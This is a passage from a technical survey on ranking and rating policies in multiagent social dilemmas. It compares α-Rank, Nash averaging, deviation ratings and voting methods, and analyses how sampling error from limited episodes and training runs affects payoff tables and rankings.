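Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, object that the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players. They say that calling α-Rank easy to compute is like calling the travelling salesman problem easy once somebody has listed every possible route. They report that α-Rank's creators replied that the full payoff table is the method's input. Both sides can be right, since one measures running time against the size of that table and the other against the number of players. The objection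 is more relevant to an analyst who starts with a list of policies and a simulator, and so still has to build the table.

Two of Yang and colleagues' stronger claims are less well supported. They conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. They argue that the obvious method takes exponential time, but that does not rule out a faster one. They also estimate that building the chain for 20 players with eight policies each would cost about $1 trillion, even with the payoff table already complete. But the operation count, processor speed and rental price they give imply about $72,000.

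Filling in the table is the greater obstacle, because those 20 players have more than 10¹⁸ profiles. A simulator running a million episodes per second would need over 36,000 years to play each profile once.

If the players are interchangeable, profiles that differ only in who uses which policy get equal shares of time, so the analyst can merge them and work with far fewer states. The same 20-player game then has 888,030 states, one for each row of a heuristic payoff table. Many of the social dilemmas in this field have interchangeable players.

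For games without that symmetry, Yang and colleagues propose a sampled variant, α^α-Rank. It begins with a guess at the long-run shares. At each step it picks a profile at random, compares the flow into that profile with its guessed share, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. It never has to store the whole chain. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, it ran about a thousand times faster than OpenSpiel's program, although its worst-case running time is no better.

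The variant can also start with a few policies per player, find the top profile, add each player's best response to it and repeat until no new policies appear. In a driving simulation with five cars and five driving policies, it found the known best profile, in which all five cars drive sensibly. The largest test, a model of magnetic spins, had about 33 million profiles.

The shortcut can fail even on the three-policy table. If the search starts with the defector and the reciprocator, mutual reciprocation ranks first. If the search then breaks the tie between the two best responses in favour of the reciprocator, it has no new policy to add and stops, although mutual defection ranks first in the full table. Yang and colleagues repeat the search from several starting lists, which makes this failure less likely but produces candidates that the method must then compare.

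Rashid and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the sampled variant assumes every payoff is quick to look up and free of noise. Payoffs from simulated episodes are slow to compute and noisy, and at large α even a tiny error can reverse an arrow in the response graph.

### What a high rank means in a dilemma

Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, apply α-Rank to agents that colour a graph together so that neighbouring points get different colours. They define several styles of play, train a deep Q-network for each and average the payoffs over repeated simulations. α-Rank then orders the combinations of styles. Koliou and Vouros look for combinations that are both stable and successful, for settings where people and programs that developed their habits separately have to work together.

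α-Rank measures only the stability. Payoffs enter the two-population version solely as the difference one player makes to its own reward by switching. In a purely cooperative task where everyone receives the same reward, a switch that helps one player helps all of them, so stability and success are related. Even then, the group can be stuck at a poor combination that no player can improve alone. In a social dilemma, a switch that helps one player can hurt the others, and the ranking ignores the harm.

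For example, suppose every player in the three-policy table loses 10 per round whenever the other player uses the unconditional defector. A player can't change its own loss by switching policies, so every Δ stays the same, and so do the arrows, takeover probabilities and long-run shares. At α = 1, the populations would still spend 96% of their time in mutual defection, but each player would get −9 per round instead of 1.

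Omidshafiei and colleagues present the method as a description of which policies last, not as advice on which to choose. For a dilemma, even the description holds only if the agents' owners behave roughly like the model's populations, trying listed policies one at a time, copying any that gives them a higher payoff and occasionally adopting one that gives the same payoff. If owners could agree to switch together, they would have no reason to stay in mutual defection. Owners who changed policy only for a clear gain would never make the first switch away from mutual reciprocation, because it leaves their payoff unchanged.

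## Other ways to solve or rank a mixed-motive table

α-Rank scores combinations of policies by how long populations would stay with them. Analysts often want something simpler, such as one number per policy. Most methods that produce one come from chess, Go and other two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same payoff, so any of them can serve as the benchmark.

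Social dilemmas are general-sum games, whose equilibria can have very different payoffs. In the three-policy table, mutual reciprocation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but each player gets 3 per round from the first and 1 from the second. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare the problem to traffic, where driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria and it is unclear which one an evaluation should use. In a social dilemma, the players' total payoff also varies, so a policy can benefit its user and hurt the group.

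### Payoffs against a chosen mix of opponents

The simplest score is a policy's average payoff against every policy on the list. In the three-policy table, the cooperator averages 2.00, the defector 2.47 and the reciprocator 2.30. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the uniform score and question whether all opponents should be weighted equally, since some matter more than others.

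The effect of the weights is easy to calculate. Let c, d and r be the shares of cooperators, defectors and reciprocators among the opponents a user expects to meet. The defector's expected payoff minus the reciprocator's is

2c + 0.1d − 1.6r

Defecting is best when the defector's average payoff is higher than the reciprocator's, and reciprocating is best when it is lower, because the cooperator never earns more than the reciprocator. With equal shares of each policy, the defector leads the reciprocator by 0.17. Without the cooperator, the reciprocator would average 1.95 and the defector 1.2.

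An analyst can also weight opponents by their share of the policy mix at an equilibrium, rather than equally, and score each policy by its regret against that mix. Patrick Jordan and colleagues proposed this in a 2007 study of a trading-agent competition. They reasoned that users seldom meet obviously flawed opponents, so success against them should count for little.

The table below gives each policy's payoff against five mixes of opponents. All but the first are equilibria.

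| Opponents | Cooperator | Defector | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| All defectors | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| All reciprocators | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 4/9 cooperators, 5/9 reciprocators | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 16/17 defectors, 1/17 reciprocators | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The defector is the best policy against defectors, has a regret of 1.6 against reciprocators, and ties with the other two in the fourth row. Its rank therefore depends on which equilibrium the analyst chooses.

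Li and Wellman compared both scores for 14 learning algorithms and three simple rules in a negotiation game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of goods, which they value differently. In one version of the game, one algorithm ranked third by average payoff but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman prefer regret because success against weak opponents can distort the average.

### Choosing the equilibrium

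Nash averaging, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, introduced for zero-sum comparisons, selects the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a mix spreads over the policies:

H = −Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ

A policy's rating is its expected payoff against the selected mix. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a zero-sum game of this kind has exactly one symmetric equilibrium with maximum entropy, and that adding duplicate policies leaves the ratings unchanged. Li and Wellman extend the idea to general-sum games, where the maximum-entropy equilibrium is not always unique. They argue that a high-entropy equilibrium rewards policies that do well against a wide range of rational opponents.

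In the three-policy table, any mix of cooperators and reciprocators with at most 4/9 cooperators is an equilibrium. Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which has 4/9 cooperators. Against that mix, a defector earns 3, the same as the other two policies, so all three get the same rating.

A small change in one payoff can change which equilibrium is selected. If the cooperator earned 2.99 instead of 3 against a reciprocator, no mix of cooperators and reciprocators would be an equilibrium, because the cooperators would do better by switching. The highest-entropy equilibrium would then be the one with 16/17 defectors, so the share of defectors in the benchmark would rise from zero to 94%. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way, and in one of their zero-sum examples a policy's rating suddenly falls from 0 to −1.5.

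Liu and colleagues build on a different selection rule, the limiting logit equilibrium. Players choose policy i with a probability proportional to exp(fᵢ/τ), where fᵢ is its expected payoff and τ is a temperature. At a very high temperature, they choose almost evenly among all policies. The analyst lowers the temperature towards zero, follows the path of equilibria and uses its endpoint, which is unique in almost all games. Liu and colleagues also point out that related methods select risk-dominant equilibria in some settings, and that the rule has approximated human play in experiments.

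When the table contains only the defector and the reciprocator, the two selection rules select different equilibria. The logit path begins at an even mix, where the reciprocator earns more, and ends at mutual reciprocation. Maximum entropy selects the mix with 16/17 defectors. The defector's regret is therefore 1.6 under the logit rule and zero under maximum entropy.

With all three policies, both rules select the mix of 4/9 cooperators and 5/9 reciprocators. If the cooperator earned 0.01 less against reciprocators, the logit path would end at mutual reciprocation, and the defector's regret would jump from zero to 1.6. Neither rule gives stable scores when payoffs are nearly tied. An analyst can avoid relying on one rule by reporting each policy's regret against every equilibrium found.

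### Ratings from coordinated play

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently, but they can sometimes do better by coordinating. In the example game of chicken, a referee could toss a coin to decide which player cooperates and which defects. The defector would get 4 and the cooperator 1, so each player would average 2.5, compared with 2 at the equilibrium in which both choose at random. This plan is a correlated equilibrium because either result of the toss leads to a pure equilibrium, so neither player would gain by disobeying.

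In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the plan before they learn which policy it assigns them. Their only alternative is to ignore the plan and always use one policy. In chicken, a player who did so would average 2 with either policy, 0.5 less than by following the plan.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) rates a policy by its average payoff when the plan assigns it. In chicken, this gives the defector 4 and the cooperator 1. The paper recommends using the coarse plan with the highest entropy among those that nearly minimize the temptation to deviate.

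For the three-policy table, such a plan would be almost exactly this:

| First player | Second player | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector | 30% | 0, 5 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 30% | 5, 0 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 40% | 3, 3 |

The defector's rating is about 5, the reciprocator's 3 and the cooperator's 0. The case for these ratings is that they take account of gains from coordination, and that linear constraints define the possible plans, which makes the plans easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The plans don't always need a referee. When no-regret algorithms, a standard type of learning algorithm, play one another, the average record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though not necessarily this particular plan.

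A rating of 5 would badly mislead someone choosing a policy. The defector earns 5 only because the plan pairs it with a cooperator every time. A player who ignored the plan and always defected would average 2.37, less than the 2.70 from following it. The plan also works only if players commit to it, since a player told to cooperate could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid the first problem by rating a policy according to what a player would gain by ignoring the plan and always using that policy. They calculate the ratings in three steps:

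1. Find the plan that makes the largest such gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the policies whose gains equal this maximum.
3. Repeat for the remaining policies without changing the ratings already fixed.

Each round is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The ratings always exist, are unique and are never positive. If one policy earns at least as much as another against every opponent, its rating is at least as high. Adding duplicate policies does not change the ratings.

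In the three-policy table, the first round gives the defector and the reciprocator a rating of −0.33 each, and the second gives the cooperator −0.60. The plan is the same one that produced ratings of 5 and 3 for the tied policies. One reason Marris and colleagues give for choosing the strictest plan is that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs. Here, however, the plan averages 2.70 per player, less than the 3 each player gets from mutual reciprocation, which is also an equilibrium.

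Marris and colleagues also compared deviation ratings with average payoffs as ways to rate policies when improving a population. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They measured progress by how much players could gain by deviating in the full game, including to policies outside the population. Both methods reduced these gains in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. Deviation ratings gave no clear advantage in average payoff, and Marris and colleagues say there is no theoretical reason to expect one.

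### Voting

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the agents. For each pair of agents, the margin is the number of voters that prefer the first minus the number that prefer the second. Their preferred method, maximal lotteries, solves a zero-sum game with these margins as payoffs, and the solution is a probability distribution over the agents. An agent that beats every other agent in pairwise votes gets a probability of 1. The analyst can then remove the winner and repeat the process to rank the rest.

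Voting does not require scores to be on a common scale. Maximal lotteries, a voting method, also resist distortion by near-duplicates, and if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner under this method, the combined group does too. Lanctot and colleagues contrast this with Nash averaging, which put all its weight on four of 54 Atari games. When they added human scores and a random agent, it again put its weight on four games, but only one was from the original four.

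They also applied voting to 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players form and betray alliances. A payoff table for all 52,958 people in the data would have about 10³³ profiles. Some voting rules predicted how players would rank in 3,000 other games significantly better than Elo ratings did, and one did significantly worse. Each vote ranks the players within one game, so it rewards finishing ahead of the other players, which in a dilemma is different from earning a high payoff.

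In the three-policy table, an analyst could let each possible opponent stand for one vote and rank the policies by what a user would earn. The opponents could also rank them by what they themselves would earn:

| Opponent | Ranking by the user's payoff | Ranking by the opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector, then the other two tied | Cooperator and reciprocator tied, then defector |
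| Defector | Defector, reciprocator, cooperator | Cooperator, reciprocator, defector |
| Reciprocator | Cooperator and reciprocator tied, then defector | Cooperator and reciprocator tied, then defector |

By the user's payoff, the defector beats each of the others by two votes to one. By the opponent's payoff, it loses to each of them by three votes to none, and the cooperator comes first. Lanctot and colleagues' guarantees hold for either set of votes, but an analyst cannot use these guarantees to choose between the two sets.

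Marris and colleagues object that votes discard the size of payoff differences, and Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be useful. For example, in a 200-round repeated prisoner's dilemma, the defector would still win the user's vote even though defecting would beat reciprocating by only 0.005 per round against a defector and lose by 1.98 per round against a reciprocator.

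*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to define an equilibrium. Each possible combination of the other players' choices counts as a vote, weighted by its probability, and a best response is any option that wins. This makes equilibrium analysis possible when people can rank their options but cannot put numbers on them. Changing the payoffs does not change the result as long as the rankings stay the same.

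For the defector and the reciprocator, a majority vote would make reciprocation a best response only when at least half of the opponents reciprocate, while with numerical payoffs it is enough for 1/17 of them to do so. Converting reliable payoffs into votes would therefore discard a lot of information.

### What a ranking is for

A self-interested user needs to forecast which policies the opponents will use. The best choice is then the policy with the highest expected payoff against them. Ranking by average payoff identifies that policy if every listed policy is equally common, and ranking by regret against an equilibrium identifies it if the other users are playing that equilibrium. The ratings based on coordinated play are relevant only if something coordinates the players' choices.

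To test whether a policy would persist, an analyst can check the regret of the profile in which everyone uses it, then use replicator dynamics or α-Rank to study how a population would change. Zero regret against a benchmark does not show that a policy would persist. For example, the defector has zero regret against the mix of 4/9 cooperators and 5/9 reciprocators, but nobody in that mix defects, so the result does not show what happens once players adopt defection.

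To find out which policy makes the group better off, an analyst has to include the other players' payoffs. The following scores again give equal weight to each of the three possible partners:

| Measure | Cooperator | Defector | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's average payoff | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.30 |
| Partner's average payoff | 3.67 | 0.63 | 2.47 |
| Total for the pair | 5.67 | 3.10 | 4.77 |
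| Payoff per player if both use the policy | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The ranking by total payoff is the reverse of the ranking by the user's own payoff. The profile in which everyone cooperates unconditionally has a regret of 2, so the ranking by total payoff doesn't imply that players will choose it.

Regret and deviation ratings cannot provide this information because, as in α-Rank, any harm to a player from the others' policies cancels out. Marris and colleagues prove this property for deviation ratings and consider it an advantage. Gemp and colleagues deliberately leave out the same information because a player can decide whether to switch without comparing the others' choices.

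The Nash bargaining score does include the partner's payoff. Li and Wellman calculate it by multiplying an agent's payoff by its opponent's when the opponent plays the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The product is larger when the total is higher and the shares are more equal. In the three-policy table, every policy earns 3 against this equilibrium, but the opponent gets 3 from a cooperator or reciprocator and only 0.5 from a defector. The cooperator and reciprocator therefore score 9 and the defector scores 1.5, although Nash averaging rates all three policies the same.

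The negotiation game shows a similar contrast between two of the simple rules. "Tough" never accepts an offer and always proposes the best deal for itself, while "Soft" accepts everything. In the version without time pressure, Tough had the higher average payoff, 4.0 against 3.8, and the lower regret, but its bargaining score was 6.6, compared with 27.0 for Soft. In a version that penalised delay and could end after any round, Soft did better on all three measures.

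*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) proposes scoring an agent by the share of the group that ends up cooperating. It tests agents both as the majority in a group and as newcomers among unfamiliar partners. Scoring this way avoids adding up payoffs that may mean different things to different players. But the designers must decide in advance what counts as cooperation, and a higher share of cooperators does not always mean a higher total payoff.

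A welfare score also depends on whose payoffs it includes. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* measures cooperation between pricing agents on a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (monopoly profits). In its tests with equal-cost sellers, each type of algorithm had at least one equilibrium that led to collusion. A score that counted only the sellers' profits would favour these equilibria, even though the high prices harm customers, who are not players in the meta-game.

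## Errors from too few simulated episodes

The payoffs in the three-policy table are exact because none of its policies uses chance. Most environments, though, include random events, such as apples growing back or a stag wandering, and trained policies often choose their actions at random too. The analyst then has to estimate the payoffs by averaging over a limited number of episodes, and a second batch of episodes with the same policies would give a slightly different table.

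### Spurious equilibria

If a prisoner's dilemma has a greed of only 0.1 and lucky episodes raise the estimate of R by 0.2, the estimated game is a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is then a spurious equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the estimated table but not of the true average payoffs.

Wellman and colleagues counted spurious equilibria in a version of their auction with three bidders, four goods and three bidding fractions. They generated 100 random games and tested all 27 pure profiles in each, after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulations per profile. They used 10,000 simulations to find the true equilibria. There were many spurious equilibria after 100 simulations, and the number fell steadily as the simulations increased. Part of that fall comes from the test, because a profile passed if its estimated regret was below a tolerance, and the tolerance was wider when there were fewer simulations.

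The estimated and true equilibria would coincide if the analyst ran infinitely many simulations, according to a 2010 result that Wellman and colleagues cite. With any finite number, exact ties can still cause errors. A cooperator and a reciprocator earn the same against a reciprocator, so if payoffs were noisy, the estimate would put the cooperator ahead about half the time, however many episodes the analyst ran. Mutual reciprocation would then have a small positive regret in the estimated payoff table, so it is safer to look for profiles with low regret than for profiles with none.

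### A bound for the whole table

How low the regret should be depends on the errors in the payoffs. Suppose every entry in the table is within ε of its true value. When a player considers switching, the estimate for the new policy may be too high by ε and the estimate for the current policy too low by ε. Hence

estimated regret ≤ true regret + 2ε

and, by the same argument in reverse,

true regret ≤ estimated regret + 2ε

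A true equilibrium therefore has an estimated regret of at most 2ε. A list of every profile that meets this limit contains all the true equilibria, and no profile on it has a true regret above 4ε. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) that this also holds when players choose randomly among policies, because an average of entries that are each within ε of their true values is also within ε of its true value.

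Greed and fear are each the difference between two entries, so their estimates can be wrong by up to 2ε. Estimates of the players' average payoff and the worst-off player's payoff can be wrong by at most ε. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows that errors in many other properties of a game have similar limits, but errors in the geometric mean of the players' payoffs do not. If one player gets 4 and the other 0, overestimating the 0 by 0.01 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.2.

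The next step is to find how many episodes make every entry accurate to within ε. Let m be the number of independent episodes per profile and c the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoff. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a single average is wrong by more than ε to

2e^(−2mε²/c²)

With N entries, the probability that at least one is wrong by more than ε is at most N times as large. Setting that equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

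m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

The table below uses δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence. A two-by-two payoff table has eight entries, one for each player in each of its four profiles.

| Policies per player | Entries | Payoff range | ε | Episodes per profile | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,154 | 4,616 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,798 | 179,800 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.025 | 4,615 | 18,460 |
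| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.05 | 28,842 | 115,368 |

Making the table 25 times larger raises the number of episodes per profile by only 56%, because N is inside a logarithm. Improving accuracy requires a larger increase, since halving ε quadruples the number of episodes.

The bound is strong enough to support the stag hunts that Yasir and colleagues found on their grid. With rewards from −1 to 25 and 5,000 episodes per pairing, ε is about 0.62, so the estimates of fear are within 1.25 of the true values. Estimated fear was about 1.5 in all three variants, so an error of this size could not change its sign for those agents. For the Schelling diagrams in *OpenSocialJax*, which have ten average payoffs and three seeds for each, ε is 99.9% of the payoff range, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

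Tuyls and colleagues applied the bound to three versions of AlphaGo that had played each other 63, 65 and 133 times. They concluded with at least 78% confidence that all the estimated win rates were within 15 percentage points of the true ones, so switching away from the strongest version could raise a player's win rate by at most 30 points. Their calculation assumes that the errors in different entries are independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues consider this assumption unnecessary, because the failure probabilities can be added even when the errors are dependent. Adding them here would reduce the confidence only to 77%.

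The data also support a limit tighter than 30 points for one alternative, which won 39% of its games against the strongest version. Even if that figure were 15 points too low, the true rate would be 54%, only 4 points above the 50% that the strongest version wins against a copy of itself.

### Getting more from each episode

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every payoff is at one end of the range or the other. Bennett's inequality uses the variance v instead:

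error ≤ c ln(2N/δ)/(3m) + √(2v ln(2N/δ)/m)

If payoffs in the first row of the table have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance v is 0.01, and Bennett's inequality requires only 110 episodes per profile, compared with 1,154 under Hoeffding's. If the variance is as large as it can be, Bennett's requires 1,230, slightly more than Hoeffding's. Analysts rarely know the variance in advance, so they estimate it from the same episodes and add an allowance for the error in that estimate. Cousins and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each entry from its own variance.

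The analyst can also reduce the variance by correcting for luck. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain game in which each simulation took seven hours of processor time and payoffs depended heavily on how much customers happened to buy. The researchers estimated how payoffs varied with demand and then adjusted each one:

adjusted payoff = observed payoff − b × (demand in this simulation − average demand)

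b is the estimated change in payoff for each extra unit of demand. The adjustment cut the number of simulations needed by up to half. Statisticians call a quantity like demand a control variate. The policies must not influence the control variate, or the adjustment would remove part of their effect. In Harvest, the initial number of apples would be suitable, but the number that grow back would not, because regrowth depends on how the agents pick the apples.

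Another way to reduce the effect of luck on a comparison is to test each policy under the same random conditions, such as the same map and starting positions. A favourable map then helps both policies, so much of its effect cancels out. If a cooperator and a reciprocator each face the same reciprocator under identical conditions, they take the same actions and get the same payoff in every episode, so the estimated difference is exactly zero.

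Some profiles need fewer episodes than others. Progressive sampling with pruning takes advantage of this:

1. Simulate every profile a modest number of times and calculate the error bounds.
2. Stop simulating any profile that no longer needs more data.
3. Simulate the rest in a larger batch, update the bounds and repeat.

Each round is another chance for a bound to fail, so the method divides the failure probability among the rounds.

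The second step has two main rules for when to stop simulating. Cousins and colleagues stop simulating an entry once its estimate is accurate enough. Regret pruning stops simulating a profile once it is very unlikely to be an equilibrium. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) found that pruning could achieve the same guarantees with far fewer samples. However, *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gave a counterexample to one of the guarantees for regret pruning. The original rule protects exact pure equilibria of the estimated table but not approximate ones, which may be all that an analyst can find. Mishra and colleagues corrected the rule and combined it with the accuracy rule. In some cases the combination needed up to 50% fewer simulations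 than the accuracy rule alone.

In a social dilemma, regret pruning can also leave the players' loss from defecting poorly estimated. Mutual cooperation in the example prisoner's dilemma has a regret of 2, so the rule would soon stop simulating it and leave only a rough estimate of R. The analyst would know that mutual defection is the equilibrium but not how much the players lose by it, R − P. To measure that loss, it is better to keep simulating until the entries are accurate enough.

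### Bootstrapping the regret

The bounds so far are cautious because they must hold for every possible pattern of noise. A bootstrap instead uses the variation in the episodes already simulated. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, apply it to regret. From each profile's m episodes, they draw m at random with replacement and average their payoffs to form a new payoff table. They calculate the chosen profile's regret in that table, repeat the process many times and take the 95th percentile of the results as an upper limit.

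Wellman and colleagues compare resampling with a bound based on Bennett's inequality in a two-bidder auction simple enough to solve exactly. With 20 simulations per profile, the bound guarantees only that each payoff is within 5.63 of its true value, so the regret of an equilibrium of the estimated table could be as high as 11.26. The equilibrium's true regret was 0.01. In 50 resampled tables, its mean regret was 0.24, and 95% of the values were below 0.72.

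Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the upper limits on regret in several kinds of game, with 10 or 100 samples per payoff. With perfect calibration, 95% of the true regrets would fall below the limit. The actual share ranged from 92% to 99.7%.

Under one proposed stopping rule, the analyst chooses a tolerable regret and keeps simulating until the bootstrap interval for a profile's regret is entirely above or below it. This distinguishes profiles whose regret is too high from those that have too little data to judge.

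The bootstrap has no comparable guarantee, and Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. Suppose two cooperators in Harvest lose the whole orchard in one episode out of 50. With 20 episodes, there is a 67% chance that the data contain no such loss. Every resampled table would then omit it, and the interval for R would be narrow and too high.

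### Why rankings are more fragile than payoffs

A small error in a payoff changes regret only a little, but it can reverse the order of two policies. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) studied the consequences for α-Rank in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*. When α is very large, the ranking depends on the direction of each arrow in the response graph, so the analyst must know which payoff is higher in every comparison. This requires each payoff to be accurate to within half the smallest difference between compared payoffs. In the table with only the defector and the reciprocator, the smallest difference is 0.1 and the payoff range is 5, so their formula gives 28,842 episodes per profile, the same as the last row of the table above.

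The ResponseGraphUCB algorithm chooses what to simulate as it runs, because the smallest payoff difference is seldom known in advance. It lists all pairs of profiles that differ in one player's policy and keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. Once the two intervals for a pair no longer overlap, it removes the pair from the list. When the list is empty, all the arrows in the response graph are correct with the chosen probability.

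In a test with ten soccer agents, the algorithm had to settle 900 comparisons. The stricter versions reached their limit of 100,000 matches without finishing. Some of them made more errors when set to a higher confidence level, because they used most of the matches on a few close comparisons and left too few for the others. In smaller, randomly generated games, versions with a relaxed stopping rule needed roughly a tenth as many samples as the others and still made fairly few errors.

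Rowland and colleagues exclude exact ties, because no method of this kind is guaranteed to stop when two payoffs are equal. The three-policy table has 18 comparisons, four of which are ties between the cooperator and the reciprocator. If the payoffs were noisy, the algorithm would probably keep simulating those four forever.

If the analyst stops anyway, a small error can change the winner. Consider these estimates, with all other entries exact:

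| Pairing (payoff of the first policy) | True payoff | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator against reciprocator | 3 | 3.03 |
| Cooperator against reciprocator | 3 | 2.97 |
| Defector against defector | 1 | 0.97 |
| Reciprocator against defector | 0.9 | 0.93 |

In the true table, a cooperating mutant loses nothing by leaving mutual reciprocation, and a reciprocating mutant loses 0.1 by leaving mutual defection. In the estimated table, these losses are 0.06 and 0.04, so mutual reciprocation is harder to leave than mutual defection. With 50 individuals in each population and α = 10, the populations spend more than 99.9% of the time in mutual defection under the true table, but more than 99.9% in mutual reciprocation under the estimated one.

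Every entry is within 0.03 of its true value, which is about the standard error of an average over 1,000 episodes if payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. Both profiles are equilibria in both tables, so an analyst who reported only equilibria and their payoffs would hardly notice the errors.

A smaller α makes the ranking less sensitive to payoff errors. In Rowland and colleagues' soccer and poker examples, about 1,000 samples per profile gave reasonably accurate scores at finite values of α, and lower values needed fewer. Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate the highest and lowest α-Rank scores a profile could have, given the confidence intervals for the payoffs. In the three-policy table, this range would be wide for mutual reciprocation, and a single score would not show that uncertainty.

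Rashid and colleagues choose each simulation by how much they expect to learn from it about the ranking, rather than trying to settle every comparison. They start with a probability distribution over possible payoffs, which lets the analyst include prior knowledge, such as that similar policies probably earn similar payoffs.

### Missing entries

Large tables often have cells that nobody has simulated. Wellman and colleagues describe one way to work with the available cells, a search that tracks the largest gain from switching found so far for each simulated profile. The search repeatedly picks the profile where this gain is smallest and simulates an untried switch from it, until some profile has passed every test. It usually needs only a small part of the table.

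In a social dilemma, the search may stop at an equilibrium that doesn't serve the analyst's purpose. If it starts from mutual defection in the three-policy table, it finds that neither the cooperator nor the reciprocator does better against a defector than another defector would, and it can stop there. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but the search has never simulated two reciprocators together, who would get three times as much as two defectors.

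The other response is to predict the missing payoffs from the known ones. Rowland and colleagues tried collaborative filtering, the technique behind many recommendation systems, on two-player games that end in a win or a loss. A common version assumes that a few numbers for each row and column can reproduce the whole table. Suppose an analyst uses two numbers for each and leaves out the cell where two reciprocators meet. The payoff predicted from the other eight cells is −0.24 per round, but the true payoff is 3 and no payoff in the game can be negative. The prediction fails because a reciprocator treats another reciprocator very differently from how it treats a defector.

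Interpolation can fail in larger groups for a similar reason. In the five-player cleaning game, suppose the analyst never simulates a group with two cleaners and instead estimates its payoffs as the midpoint between those of the neighbouring groups. The estimates are 1.5 for a cleaner and 3.5 for a non-cleaner, while the true payoffs are 3 and 5. With these estimates, the payoff table has a stable group of three cleaners instead of two. The true equilibrium depends on the jump in benefits when a second player cleans, which interpolation smooths away.

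### Confidence in the type of game

A bootstrap can also show how secure a label such as "prisoner's dilemma" is:

1. For each pairing of policies, draw as many episodes as the original data contain, putting each back before the next draw. Keep the two players' payoffs from an episode together, because S and T come from the same episodes and their errors may be related.
2. Calculate R, P, S and T from the drawn episodes.
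3. Check the conditions for a social dilemma and note whether the table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken, a stag hunt or none of these.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the share of each type.

Two-agent Harvest had a greed of 0.6 and a fear of 0.07. If each of its four average payoffs had an independent standard error of 0.05, greed would be positive in practically every resampled table, but fear in only about 84% of them. An analyst who used only greed and fear would classify about 84% of the tables as prisoner's dilemmas and 16% as games of chicken. If the analyst also required 2R > T + S, fewer than 1% would count as dilemmas. Analysts should therefore state which conditions they use.

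The 84% is not the probability that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If fear were exactly zero, the share of resampled tables with positive fear would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, no matter how many episodes the analyst simulated. A share of 97% or more would then occur 3% of the time.

A report of the shares should therefore include estimates of greed and fear, each with an interval. In the Harvest illustration, the 95% interval for fear would run from −0.07 to 0.21, so fear is at most small for these agents, whichever label the table gets.

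## Errors from too few training runs and from the choice of policies

Simulating more episodes gives no information about the policies that the same algorithm would have produced from another random seed, and those policies can behave very differently. In Willis and colleagues' five-seed study of Commons Harvest, when agents kept a third of their own reward, the group's total reward averaged 295, with a standard deviation of 171 between training runs.

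### Two sources of variance

Suppose an analyst trains n runs and simulates m episodes with each. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between the runs' true average payoffs, and σ_ep the standard deviation between episodes of the same run. The standard error of the overall average is

√(σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm))

More episodes per run shrink only the second term. With σ_run = 0.5 and σ_ep = 1, the standard errors are:

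| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.072 |

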